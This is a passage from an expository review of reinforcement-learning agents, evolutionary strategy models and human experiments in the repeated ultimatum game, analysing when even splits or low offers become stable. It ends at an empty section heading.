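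The proposer, meanwhile, could keep 0.7 by offering 0.3. Its estimate for that offer starts below 1, and even a proposer that already valued low–low at 7 would need about 12 trials to raise the estimate from 0.5 to above 5, which takes some 3,600 rounds at one trial in 300. Half–low therefore lasts for a while before giving way to low–low. Zhang and colleagues found the same preference for the low offer in agents with fixed roles. When those agents gave little weight to anything but their own payoff, half–low was the only one of the nine states in which proposers' estimates favoured the low offer on average.

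A pair in low–low may or may not reach an even split. The responder's estimate for accepting 0.3 approaches 3. If the responder then explores and demands half, neither agent earns anything, and the pair moves to low–half, where both agents consult a different row of their tables. If the proposer's row favours offering half and the responder demands half again, they make a deal and can go on splitting evenly. The refusal is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 3. If the proposer offers 0.3 again and the responder accepts, the refusal is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the responder learns not to repeat it. Because the pair has seldom visited low–half, that row's random starting values and a few early trials can determine which happens.

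A pair can also leave half–half. If the responder explores a low threshold, it still receives half in that round, but the pair is now in half–low, where the proposer learns to offer 0.3. Early in a run, the pair can then stay in low–low permanently.

Zheng and colleagues checked this account by counting how often 500 pairs moved from each state to each of the others. Between about 90,000 and two million rounds, the net movement ran from half–low to low–low, from low–low to half–half and, more weakly, from half–half back to half–low. Around round 24 million, nearly every round repeated the one before, as either half–half or low–low. The little net movement that remained followed the same loop. A responder in a fair pair lowered its threshold by chance, the proposer lowered its offer, and the two went back to splitting evenly.

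### How many refusals are worth making

The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes refusing an offer as an immediate loss that leads to a larger total payoff later, because it forces the proposer to offer more. It doesn't specify how large a loss is worth taking, but the payoffs are enough for a rough estimate.

Accepting 0.3 forever is worth 3. Refusing n times in a row and then receiving half forever is worth 0.9ⁿ × 5, because the even splits start n rounds later. Refusing is therefore better if 0.9ⁿ exceeds 0.6, which holds for up to four refusals (0.9⁴ is 0.656 and 0.9⁵ is 0.590). With a low option of 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the limit rises to 15 refusals.

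This calculation is simpler than the simulation because it ignores exploration and assumes that the proposer gives in for good after exactly n refusals and that the responder knows this. A Q-learner's estimates reflect only what has happened to it. Still, the calculation shows what a responder can gain by holding out, and it fits the decline in fair play as l rises, since a responder with less to gain has fewer chances to find out that holding out works.

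It also gives the γ above which a single refusal can benefit the responder. If the proposer gives in at once, refusing is worth γ times the value of even splits, so γ has to exceed l/0.5. This threshold is 0.6 when l is 0.3 and 0.9 when l is 0.45. Zheng and colleagues' pairs were about evenly divided between fair play and the low strategy at these same two settings, where one refusal would leave the responder no better or worse off than accepting. The match could be a coincidence, since there are only two points and α was nearly the same in both, but below the threshold no refusal can benefit the responder, however readily the proposer gives in.

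### Why a settled proposer is hard to move

A proposer may have made low deals for so long that its estimate for the low offer in low–low has reached 7, while its estimate for offering half is 5. If it expects even splits to follow a refusal, the state it enters after one is worth 5, and each refusal moves the estimate for the low offer a tenth of the way towards 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. After n refusals that estimate is 4.5 + 2.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below the estimate for offering half at the sixteenth refusal.

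The responder can afford only four. The same calculation for other values of l gives:

| Low option l | Value to the responder of low splits forever | Most refusals worth making | Refusals needed to change a settled proposer's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | None (one breaks even) | 7 |

At every value of l, a proposer that has settled on an offer sticks to it for longer than a responder keeps refusing, if the responder stops once refusing no longer benefits it. The gap is proportionally smallest at l = 0.1, where nearly all pairs end up splitting evenly.

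The sixteen refusals all have to come directly after a low deal, because the proposer consults its low–low row only then. A run of refusals keeps the pair in low–half instead, where the estimate for the low offer falls by only 1% each time, so it would take 34 in a row to bring it from 7 to below 5. Isolated refusals are even less effective. If the responder always accepts the low offer in the next round, the proposer learns that a refusal only delays the next low deal, and its estimate for the low offer never falls below 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

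A single refusal would be enough to get the responder half if the proposer preferred the low offer after a low deal but half after a refusal. Once a pair has settled on low–low, the proposer usually doesn't have these preferences, because the responder's few exploratory refusals have led straight back to low deals.

A Q-learning responder does not do this calculation either, and one that had learned to expect half would keep refusing well after it stopped being worthwhile. Its estimate in low–half also falls by 1% per refusal, so the estimate takes 51 refusals to drop from 5 to below 3. But a responder in a settled low pair does not expect half, and after a stray demand for half it goes back to accepting 0.3. Change therefore has to come early, since about 118 low deals in a row are enough to raise the proposer's estimate for the low offer from 0.5 to above 5, more than even splits could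 ever be worth.

### What holds an even split in place

In a fair pair, the proposer has little reason to experiment. If it offers 0.3, the responder refuses, so the proposer earns nothing that round and the value it assigns to that offer falls from 5 to 4.5. Zheng and colleagues found that half–half followed low–half more than 70% of the time. That figure averages over all pairs, most of which split evenly, so it mainly reflects fair pairs returning to half after a stray low offer.

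The responder's position is weaker, because only the proposer's reaction makes demanding half worth more than accepting less. If the responder lowers its threshold, the next offer is 0.3 instead of 0.5. That loss of 0.2 one round later is worth 0.18 now, so the responder's estimate for the low threshold settles at 4.82, compared with 5 for demanding half.

Stray low offers reduce this small advantage. Each time the proposer explores an offer of 0.3 and the responder refuses it, the responder earns nothing instead of 0.5, and its estimate for demanding half falls by 0.5α. With α at 0.1, the estimate falls by 0.05, and later even splits gradually restore it. With α at 0.9, it falls by 0.45, and the responder lowers its threshold after a single stray offer. One such offer is enough if α exceeds 0.4γ, because the fall of 0.5α is then larger than 0.2γ. For a low offer l, the limit on α is γ(1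 − 2l). At l = 0.4 the limit drops to 0.2γ, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that fair play then needed a smaller α and a larger γ.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove, as a general result in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, that a set of learned habits is stable under Q-learning if, in every situation, each agent's usual action is worth strictly more to it in the long run than any alternative, given what the others do. If exploration is ignored, both surviving outcomes meet this condition. In one, agents offer and accept 0.3 in every situation. In the other, they split evenly in every situation except half–low, where the proposer offers 0.3, the responder accepts it, and both then return to half. The second produces exactly the loop that Zheng and colleagues observed in settled pairs.

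Geng and colleagues also calculated how often chance moves learners from one stable outcome to another in a Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but are safer not cooperating. The rate of switching falls exponentially as α shrinks. Halving α roughly squares the rate, so a switch that happened once in a thousand periods would happen about once in a million. Their agents learned from large batches of rounds, while the ultimatum agents update after every round, so the exact formula doesn't apply here. But the general pattern suggests why exploration rarely dislodges a settled pair when α is 0.1.

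Before habits form, a small α may have the opposite effect. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) finds that a small α and a large γ generally favour cooperation, and suggests that cautious updates keep agents from settling on defection too early. Similarly cautious updates would give responders more time to learn that holding out can work.

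The agents' starting estimates of each action's value also matter. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied Q-learners that, like the ultimatum agents, remember one round. Three strategies sustain themselves in this game, including always defecting. The researchers proved that learners who start out defecting can move to cooperation if their starting estimates are high enough, because each disappointing result makes an untried action look better by comparison.

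Starting values between 0 and 1 discourage exploration in far-sighted ultimatum agents, whose settled values for a successful deal lie between 2 and 8. Almost any deal soon looks better than the untried options, so agents stick with whatever works first. If the estimates started at 10, agents would try each option in a state before settling on one, and the share of fair pairs might be different. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the starting range. For short-sighted agents with γ at 0.1, settled values run from about 0.2 to 0.9, which is inside that range, so the agents' initial optimism also varies across the maps over α and γ.

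### What the boundary formula marks

Zheng and colleagues derive a formula linking the two learning parameters, α = 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ). They start from a proposer settled in low–low, whose estimate for the low offer is 0.7/(1 − γ). The responder explores and demands half. The proposer earns nothing and enters a state worth 0.5/(1 − γ), because even splits are assumed to follow. The updated estimate is therefore:

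(1 − α) × 0.7/(1 − γ) + α × γ × 0.5/(1 − γ)

The boundary lies where this equals 0.5/(1 − γ), the value of offering half. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives:

0.7 − 0.7α + 0.5αγ = 0.5

0.2 = α(0.7 − 0.5γ)

Dividing by the bracket gives the formula. When α is above the boundary, one refusal makes a settled proposer switch to offering half. With γ = 0.9, the boundary is α = 0.8. This is the same calculation that earlier gave sixteen refusals at α = 0.1, now solved for a single refusal.

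This line roughly marks the edge of the region where the half–low state appears, not the region where fairness emerges. In half–low, a proposer offers half to a responder who would take 0.3. Zheng and colleagues introduce the line as an analysis of how stable fairness is, but they draw it on the map of half–low, where it matches the simulations well except when γ is close to 1. They attribute that gap to slow convergence. The line fits half–low because a proposer above it raises its offer to half after a single stray refusal, while the responder goes back to its low threshold.

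The formula does not predict where the low strategy replaces fair play. At a γ of 0.6 it gives an α of 0.5, but in Zheng and colleagues' example at that γ, the two outcomes are evenly balanced at an α of 0.12.

They tried to derive a matching condition for the responder and concluded this was not feasible. In low–low, a responder whose partner explores an offer of half earns more, so it has no reason to change its threshold. A condition can be derived if the responder starts from half–half, where a stray low offer gives it a reason to lower its demand.

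### When fairness fails

When l is 0.3, three conditions help predict the outcome. Refusing an offer can benefit a responder only if γ is above 0.6. One stray low offer makes a responder in a fair pair stop demanding half if α is above 0.4γ. One refusal makes a settled proposer stop offering 0.3 above the boundary given by the formula. The table shows which conditions hold in six settings, alongside the outcomes that Zheng and colleagues report.

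| α | γ | Can a refusal pay? | Does one stray low offer end the demand for half? | Does one refusal end the low offer? | Outcome in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | Yes | No | No | Nearly all fair |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes | No | No | Mostly fair, otherwise low |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | Breaks even | No | No | Fair and low equally common |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No | Yes | No | Low |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A shifting mix |
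| 0.9 | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Low thresholds, all three offers |

The conditions separate the failures from one another, although they cover only one event at a time, leave out the rest of the pair's history, and were tested in just six settings.

Agents with α and γ both at 0.1 remember well but are short-sighted. Accepting 0.3 forever is worth 0.33 to such a responder, while refusing would be worth only 0.056 even if it brought even splits from the next round on. So a responder in low–low never learns to refuse. Even splits that arise by luck give way to low–low, because demanding half is worth only 0.02 more than accepting less, and refusing one low offer lowers the estimated value of demanding half by 0.05.

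With both parameters at 0.9, agents care about the future but barely remember the past. A single refusal cuts the proposer's estimate for the low offer from 7 to 4.75, just under the 5 for offering half. The refusal affects only the row for low–low, so the proposer keeps offering half after every low deal until it happens to try 0.3 there again. One acceptance then reverses its preference. This may explain why nearly half of all low–low rounds led to half–low. Responders change just as quickly and cannot hold to a demand long enough to turn these offers into a lasting even split. Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting movements between states as scattered, with no dominant path.

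When α is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, agents are forgetful and short-sighted. Responders accept any offer because the current payoff is nearly all that counts. Proposers should therefore offer 0.3 every time, but they forget too quickly to do so consistently.

Against a responder who accepts anything, offers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 are worth about 0.78, 0.56 and 0.22 to the proposer. If the responder explores a higher threshold and refuses 0.3 once, the proposer's estimate for that offer can drop to roughly 0.15, below the estimate for 0.8. The proposer then offers half. If the responder happens to demand 0.8 next, the estimate for half falls too, and the proposer offers 0.8, which no responder can refuse. With γ at 0.9, a refused offer of half would still be worth 4.55, against 2 for an offer of 0.8, which is why the far-sighted but forgetful proposers seldom go that high.

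Good memory and foresight are not enough for fair play if the proposer doesn't know the responder's last threshold. Zhang and colleagues ran a version with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9 in which the proposer's state contained only its own last offer. When both agents learned from payoffs alone, fair play vanished and every pair ended up in low–low.

Demanding half gives the responder a small advantage of 0.18 over accepting less, and only because the proposer notices a lower threshold and cuts its next offer. If the proposer cannot see the threshold, this advantage disappears, and each stray low offer then makes a lower threshold look better to the responder. Pairs whose proposer knew only whether its last offer succeeded would probably struggle to sustain even splits too, because the proposer could not tell from an accepted offer of half whether the responder would have taken 0.3.

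## Repeated play with the same partner: learning and evolution compared

Far-sighted Q-learners came to demand half because a proposer who met a refusal could respond by offering more. Players who choose a strategy by reasoning have the same incentive when they expect to meet again. Repeated-game theory shows which divisions such players could sustain, and evolutionary theorists have recently worked out which of those would survive competition between strategies. Their answer differs sharply from the Q-learning result, because under strong selection even splits become rarer as the expected future gets longer.

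### What a future does to the self-interested prediction

In the mini-ultimatum game with fixed roles, the proposer offers either half or a smaller share l, and the responder sees the offer before accepting or rejecting it. After each round, the same two players play another with continuation probability δ. Both players are *Homo economicus*.

Suppose the proposer offers half and the responder refuses l. If the responder ever accepts l, the proposer offers l from then on and the responder takes it. A responder who meets a low offer then has two options:

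- accept, and get l in every round, which is worth l/(1 − δ)
- refuse, and get nothing now but half in every later round, which is worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ)

Refusing a low offer is at least as good for the responder as accepting it when δ ≥ 2l. The proposer then has no reason to make a low offer, because it would earn nothing that round and would offer half afterwards anyway. Self-interested players would also settle on low offers if each round were played on its own, so the fallback to low offers doesn't rely on a threat that either player wouldn't want to carry out, and the even split is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

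The condition is easy to meet. If l is 0.05, δ need only be 0.1, so the game lasts 1.1 rounds on average. If l is 0.3, δ has to be 0.6, which is also the lowest γ at which a single refusal could leave a Q-learner better off.

When offers are finely divisible, self-interested players can sustain any division if they expect to meet at least twice on average. Suppose the usual offer is a share x, and a responder who ever accepts less gets nothing from then on. The most tempting lower offer is just under x. Accepting it yields roughly x once, while refusing it yields x in every later round, worth δx/(1 − δ). Refusing is therefore at least as good whenever δ is at least one half, which corresponds to an average of at least two meetings, whatever x is.

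Tiny offers also remain an equilibrium, because players can repeat the one-round equilibrium in every round. Such results, called folk theorems, show that self-interest need not lead to tiny offers, but they give no reason to expect an offer of half rather than a tenth or nine-tenths.

If the responder sees each offer before answering and both players know which round is the last, the responder accepts any offer in that round. Refusing an offer in the round before therefore cannot bring better offers later, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. If the players instead choose offers and thresholds simultaneously, an equal split is an equilibrium even in the last round. Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010) note in *Learning (Not) To Yield* that this game's many equilibria allow folk theorems for a fixed number of rounds as well.

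Alternating roles also weaken the threat, because a pair that takes turns making low offers already averages half each. A responder who refuses a low offer to move the pair to even splits gives up l now and the larger share it would get as proposer next time, and it never gains by this. Even splits are still possible in equilibrium, but they need a harsher punishment than a return to mutual low offers.

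### Reactive strategies in two populations

When players in the mini-ultimatum game choose simultaneously, offering and demanding half in every round is an equilibrium at any δ, even zero, so we learn little from the existence of such an equilibrium. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) applied a stricter test, evolutionary stability, to repeated play.

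In their model, proposers and responders form separate populations. Each proposer plays a repeated game with a responder, in fixed roles, and both choose between half and l at the same moment. A player's choice depends only on the partner's last move, which makes the strategy "reactive". There are four pure strategies in each role:

- always half
- always low
- complier, which copies the partner's last move, so that a proposer offers what the responder last demanded and a responder demands what the proposer last offered
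- anti-complier, which does the opposite of the partner's last move

Compliers and anti-compliers open with half. Payoffs are averages over the expected length of the game, 1/(1 − δ) rounds.

The four pairings in which each player is either always half or a complier lead to an even split in every round. Three others lead to low offers that the responder accepts, at least from the second round on: low proposers with low responders, low proposers with compliers, and compliers with low responders.

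Mandal and colleagues call a pair of strategies stable if, whenever the mix of residents and mutants is slightly altered, the residents out-earn the mutants in at least one of the two populations. In a single round, low offers with low acceptance thresholds are stable. Offering half and accepting nothing less is not, because responders who would accept less earn just as much while every offer is half.

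### Where the critical value comes from

The proposers and responders here are compliers, except for a few always-low players in each role. The table gives average payoffs per round for l = 0.05, with the proposer's payoff first.

| Proposer and responder | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Complier and complier | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Complier and always low | 0.635, 0.365 | 0.905, 0.095 |
| Always low and complier | 0.285, 0.015 | 0.855, 0.045 |
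| Always low and always low | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |

The third row decides the outcome. An always-low proposer earns nothing in the first round, because the complier responder opens by demanding half. The responder then copies the low offer, and the proposer keeps 1 − l in every later round, for an average of δ(1 − l). A complier proposer earns 1 − h, where h is the high offer, here half. The complier's advantage is:

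(1 − h) − δ(1 − l)

Complier responders have an advantage over always-low responders too. They earn h from a complier proposer, while an always-low responder earns h once and l afterwards:

h − [(1 − δ)h + δl] = δ(h − l)

This is always positive, but it doesn't help if only the proposers mutate, since the responders are then all alike. Stability therefore depends on the proposers, and their advantage is positive only when δ is below the critical value:

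δc = (1 − h)/(1 − l)

With h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, δc is 0.526. An always-low proposer gives up 0.5 in the first round and gains 0.45 in each later one, so it earns more overall if the expected number of further rounds exceeds 1.11. The "short" games in which compliers compete successfully thus last about two rounds on average. Raising l to 0.3 raises δc to 0.714, which corresponds to an average of three and a half rounds.

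### Which fair pairs survive

Mandal and colleagues found that two of the four fair pairs can be stable against always-low mutants in both roles. Compliers in both roles are stable only below δc. Complier proposers with always-half responders are stable at every δ, because always-half responders reject every offer from an always-low proposer, and a complier soon starts making low offers to an always-low responder.

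A proposer that always offers half does not form a stable pair with any responder. Its offer never drops, so a responder loses nothing by lowering its threshold, and responders drift towards accepting less. Zhang and colleagues' learners failed in a similar way when the proposer could not see the responder's last threshold.

No fair pair passes the test against the other two kinds of unfair mutants, but some of these failures mean little. Compliers in both roles count as unstable against low proposers with complier responders, even when δ is below δc, because the test requires a strict inequality and the mutant responders' payoffs must tie with those of the residents, who use the same strategy. The low proposers still earn less than the residents.

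However, even the sturdiest pair can give way to low offers if the future is long enough. Among complier proposers, always-half and complier responders both receive half in every round, so complier responders can become common by chance. Low proposers can't profit from this if δ is below δc, but they can if it is above. Once low proposers spread, complier responders do better than always-half responders, who now earn nothing. The resulting population of low proposers and complier responders is stable against complier or always-half proposers paired with always-half responders.

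### What happens in finite populations

Mandal and colleagues then followed populations of 2 to 100 players in each role, in which everyone started out playing always low. New strategies appeared in each population with a probability of 1% per step, and very occasionally in both at once. A new strategy either took over its population or died out before the next one arrived. A parameter w set how strongly payoffs affected who reproduced, as in Rand and colleagues' model. They used simulated takeover probabilities to calculate how common each of the 16 pairs of strategies would be after 100,000 generations, and then the share of play that was half–half.

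When w was 0.1, chance dominated, and fairness hardly varied with population size or δ. When w was 0.5 or 1, fairness fell as population size or δ increased, and in large populations it dropped suddenly near δc. With 50 players in each role and w = 1, complier proposers paired with complier or always-half responders were the most common at δ = 0.3. At δ = 0.9, compliers in both roles had almost vanished, while low proposers with complier responders and players who were low in both roles were common. Most of the remaining fairness came from complier proposers with always-half responders.

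The opening moves explain a small part of the decline. Three of the four strategies in each role open with half, so nine of the 16 pairs begin with an even split, and the first round is a larger share of a shorter game. If all 16 pairs were equally common, half–half would make up about 47% of play at δ = 0.3 and 33% at δ = 0.9 without any selection. This effect changes smoothly with δ, so it can't explain the sudden drop near δc.

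### Why a longer future has opposite effects

Although δ and γ weight future payoffs in the same way, Zheng and colleagues' agents made even splits more often as γ rose, while fairness in the evolutionary model fell as δ rose. The two models also differ in several other ways.

| | Q-learners | Reactive strategies |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Each agent's estimates, during play | How common each strategy is, between games |
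| Low option | 0.3 in the main simulations | 0.05 in the finite populations |
| Memory | Last offer and last threshold | Partner's last move |
| Length of the game | 100 million rounds, whatever γ is | 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average |
| Mistakes during play | Each agent deviates about once in 150 rounds | None |
| Opening demand | Random | Half, except for always-low responders |

The difference in length explains much of what happens when the future counts for little. At δ = 0.3 a game lasts 1.4 rounds on average, so an always-low proposer paired with a complier responder mostly faces the responder's opening demand for half. The evolutionary model assumes that demand, whereas a short-sighted Q-learner has to learn it and can't, because it only compares a small payoff now with nothing.

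When future rounds count for a lot, the outcome depends on who benefits from a refusal. In a Q-learning pair, the proposer who is refused also makes the next offer, so the responder can collect the reward for holding out. In the evolutionary model, an always-low proposer never changes its offer during a game. An always-half responder who keeps refusing it only lowers the earnings of low proposers as a group, which benefits every responder in the population. A complier responder gets the same benefit and also earns δl from each low proposer it meets. When low proposers are common, selection therefore favours the responders who give way.

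Compliance also works differently in the ultimatum game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who copies a partner's defection punishes it, and the punishment matters more when the game is longer. In the ultimatum game, a responder who copies a low offer accepts the next one, so a longer game makes the responder's compliance more profitable for the proposer. Q-learners can change a habit that lowers their payoff, but a complier keeps complying for the whole game, and selection acts only afterwards.

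The two models do agree on what an even split requires when the future is long. In Zheng and colleagues' settled fair pairs, the proposer cuts its offer if the responder's threshold drops, and the responder keeps demanding half after a stray low offer. These strategies closely resemble a complier proposer paired with an always-half responder, the only fair pair that always-low mutants cannot displace at high δ.

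Both models have simultaneous moves, so these can't explain the contrast. They do affect the evolutionary result, because a complier responder reacts to a low offer one round late. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that responders in the standard game see the offer before answering, and they propose models with alternating moves as a next step.

Neither group has varied the remaining differences one at a time. It would be informative to run Q-learners in short games of random length, or with a memory of only the partner's last move, and to let evolving strategies react to both players' moves.

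Mistakes would probably matter as well. If the proposer in a fair complier pair offers l once by accident, the responder refuses. In the next round the proposer copies the demand for half and the responder copies the low offer, so they make a deal at half. Each then copies the other again, and the pair alternates between refusals and deals until another mistake occurs. Each player's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With an always-half responder, the same mistake leads to only one refusal. Mistakes might therefore favour firm responders over compliers, which would make even splits more stable at high δ than the model predicts.

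### Proposers that follow a fixed rule

Players in earlier studies of the iterated game had a simpler memory. *Strategies generalization and payoff fluctuation optimization in the iterated ultimatum game* (Almeida, da Silva and Martinez, 2014) compares players without memory to players whose offers depend on the last decision. *Randomness and Arbitrary Coordination in the Reactive Ultimatum Game* (da Silva, Valverde and Lamb, 2015) gives the equations for the second kind, in which the proposer raises its offer by a small step ε after a refusal and lowers it by ε after an acceptance.

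If the responder accepts with a fixed probability a, the average offer changes by ε(1 − 2a) per round, so it rises when the responder refuses more than half the time. Over t + 1 rounds, starting from an offer O₀, the responder earns the most with:

a = ¼[1 + 2O₀/(tε)]

Suppose the first offer is 0.2, the step is 0.01 and there are 101 rounds. The responder does best by accepting each offer with probability 0.35, which earns about 12.4 in total. A responder who accepts everything drives the offer down to zero and earns 2.1. Refusing almost two offers in three therefore earns nearly six times as much, even though neither player cares about fairness.

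Da Silva and colleagues also let the probability of acceptance equal the offer, so that a responder accepts 0.3 three times in ten. The average offer then follows:

next offer = (1 − 2ε) × current offer + ε

It converges to one half from any starting point, and with ε = 0.01 the remaining gap halves about every 34 rounds.

The rule for adjusting offers determines this result, not the bargaining. Offers stop changing when responders accept and refuse equally often, and the model assumes that responders accept an offer of 0.5 exactly half the time. If they accepted offers of 0.3 half the time, offers would settle at 0.3. Responders also refuse half of all offers at the supposedly fair outcome. Da Silva and colleagues studied networks in which proposers make the same offer to several neighbours. With four neighbours, their equations give an offer of about 0.16 if proposers cut it after a single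 acceptance, and about 0.84 if they cut it only when all four accept.

### People who can influence the next offer

Na, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability*, tested people against almost the same kind of rule. Forty-eight participants responded to offers of a share of $20, for 40 rounds in each of two conditions. They believed they were playing members of two teams, but a computer made the offers, starting at $5. In the controllable condition, the next offer rose by $0, $1 or $2 after a refusal and fell by $0, $1 or $2 after an acceptance. In the other condition, offers varied at random around $5.

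Nobody told the participants about this difference, yet they used it. The mean offer they received was $5.90 when they had influence and $4.80 when they didn't. They refused about half of all offers in both conditions. With influence, they refused 66% of offers between $4 and $6, compared with 45% without it, and 28% of offers between $7 and $9, compared with 8%. They were no more likely to refuse the lowest offers. The choices fitted a model in which people plan about two rounds ahead, and an online study of 1,342 people supported this finding. So people refuse some offers to get better ones, including offers they would accept if they couldn't influence the next one.

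The computer always gave way, but a human proposer may hold out too. Earlier experiments had rematched players in every round, which prevented them from building a reputation with one partner. In *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, Slembeck (1999) had the same two people play each other repeatedly and found that average behaviour was more competitive and more offers were refused. Slembeck also identified a significant number of "tough" players alongside the fair ones.

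Mandal and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that repeated interaction can promote fairness, and compare its tough responders to their own always-half responders. The comparison is reasonable, but the experiment found more conflict and more competitive play, which is poor evidence that repetition promotes fairness. Avrahami and colleagues call the conflict rates "outrageous" and suggest that both sides start out unyielding in the hope of profiting later. In *Reasons for Conflict* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher likewise report that people invest in a reputation for tough bargaining, which can cause conflict.

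Avrahami and colleagues tested a case between fixed partners and strangers. They divided 128 students into groups of four proposers and four responders, who kept their roles for 100 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner from the group each time. Each pair had 10 points to split, with the proposer's offer and the responder's threshold chosen simultaneously. Offers averaged 4.97 points and thresholds 4.80. Judging by the students' earnings, around 97% of meetings ended in a deal, so the prospect of meeting again does not have to lead to frequent rejections.

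Equal sharing became more common over the first 50 rounds and declined steeply near the end. The decline came mainly from the responders, who lowered their thresholds once few rounds remained in which a refusal could influence anyone. A responder who demands half for strategic reasons would do the same. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011), which pools seven papers, finds a different pattern when partners change: experienced responders refused low offers more often and accepted high ones more often.

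## Agents that are also rewarded for fairness

Far-sighted Q-learning responders refuse low offers because refusing has brought them better offers from the same partner. Other researchers give agents a second reason to refuse by also rewarding them for equal payoffs. Once a pair's behavior has settled, both kinds of agent may demand half in every round. But when a refusal can no longer change later offers, a responder rewarded only for money accepts anything, while one also rewarded for equality may still refuse.

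### What it costs to be behind or ahead

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), describe a player who dislikes being ahead as well as being behind. If the player earns x and the other earns y, the player's utility is:

U = x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0)

The weight a is the penalty for each unit by which the player is behind, and b is the penalty for each unit by which the player is ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt write them as α and β, but α is the learning rate here.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that b is at least 0 and less than 1. At b = 1, a player would throw away a dollar to reduce a lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on a. Someone with a = 4 would give up a dollar if that cost a richer opponent $1.25.

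Suppose a responder with a = 0.6 gets an offer of 0.2. The proposer would keep 0.8, so accepting is worth 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.16. Refusing is worth 0 because both players get nothing, so the responder refuses. An offer of 0.3 is worth 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, so the responder accepts. The lowest acceptable offer is about 0.273, by the formula a/(1 + 2a) given earlier. An a of one third is enough to make a responder refuse any offer below 0.2.

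Raising an offer by one cent costs the proposer a cent and narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs by two. A proposer with b above 0.5 therefore offers half, even to a responder who can't refuse, while one with b below 0.5 offers as little as the responder will accept.

A taste for equality does not always show in behaviour. If several responders compete and the proposer pays only one of those who accept, a single refusal can't prevent an unequal outcome. Fehr and Schmidt show that even responders strongly averse to inequality may then accept an offer of zero. In one such experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, by the fifth round 71% of responders were willing to accept zero, and offers averaged 15%. Learners driven by money also reach unequal outcomes under competition, as Roth and Erev's simulated buyers did, so competitive games do little to distinguish a taste for equality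 from money-driven learning.

### The 2008 agents

In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) used this utility as the reward for a learning proposer. The proposer divided 100 units and adjusted its claim by trying random variations, as the continuous-offer learners did. The responder followed a fixed rule, refusing whenever its own utility fell below zero. Each setting had 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds, all starting from an even split, with a = 0.6.

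| Proposer's b | Can the responder refuse? | Predicted share for the responder | Learned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 | 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 27.3 | 27.7 |

The agents matched the theory closely, although the runs in the last row varied, with a standard deviation of 5.5. They matched people less well. De Jong and colleagues cite an average human offer of about 40% and a refusal rate of 16%. To make a selfish-leaning proposer offer 40, the responder would need a = 2. Including some proposers with b above 0.5 would also raise the average offer, but all the agents in a simulation had the same weights.

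The responder's threshold was built in, so the last row shows only that a proposer can learn to find it. Zhong and colleagues' proposers, which were rewarded only for money, also learned to find fixed thresholds. The row with b = 0.7 is more distinctive because that proposer gives half without any threat of rejection. On the network described earlier, offers from similar learners without this utility fell to almost nothing unless fixed agents kept them higher.

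De Jong and colleagues also tried a version in which agents took shares from the pool in turn and the last one received the remainder. Three agents ended with 41, 41 and 18. The first could have taken about 64 without being refused, but the first two raised their claims at the same time until the last agent was close to refusing. Their shares were equal because they learned simultaneously, not because they disliked inequality.

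### One table for money and one for fairness

Zhang and colleagues let both players learn. Each agent keeps one role throughout and has two Q-tables, each covering the usual nine states and three actions. The money table learns from the agent's payoff. The fairness table learns from a reward r, which the agent earns whenever both payoffs are equal. The agent then picks the action with the largest combined value:

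(1 − ω) × money entry + ω × fairness entry

The fairness weight ω runs from 0 to 1. At ω = 0, the agent is the selfish learner that splits evenly about 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues label this baseline ω = 1 in one place, which must be a mistake. The other settings are the usual ones, with amounts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.

With r = 0.2, an even split repeated forever is worth 5 in the money table and 2 in the fairness table. At ω = 0.5, these combine to 3.5. A low split is worth 7 and 0 to the proposer, which also combine to 3.5.

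The money table is updated as if the agent's next action will be the most lucrative one, and the fairness table as if it will be the fairest one, but the agent can take only one action. The combined number may therefore not be the value of any plan the agent could follow. A single table trained on the weighted sum of both rewards would avoid this problem, and comparing the two designs would show whether the problem affects the results.

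As ω or r increased, the share of proposers offering half rose from about 85% to nearly 100%. Responders were less predictable. Their demand for half first became more common, then gave way to the low threshold, and then recovered. With r = 0.2, Zhang and colleagues followed 500 pairs at each of three weights:

| Fairness weight ω | Offers | Thresholds | Typical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly half, some low | Mostly half, some low | Half–half, otherwise low–low |
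| 0.5 | Half | Low more often than half | Much half–low |
| 0.8 | Half | Half more often than low | Mostly half–half, some half–low |

As before, the offer comes first in each name. Average payoffs were equal at both of the higher weights, so the change in the responders' threshold barely affected them.

### Why responders relax and then stiffen

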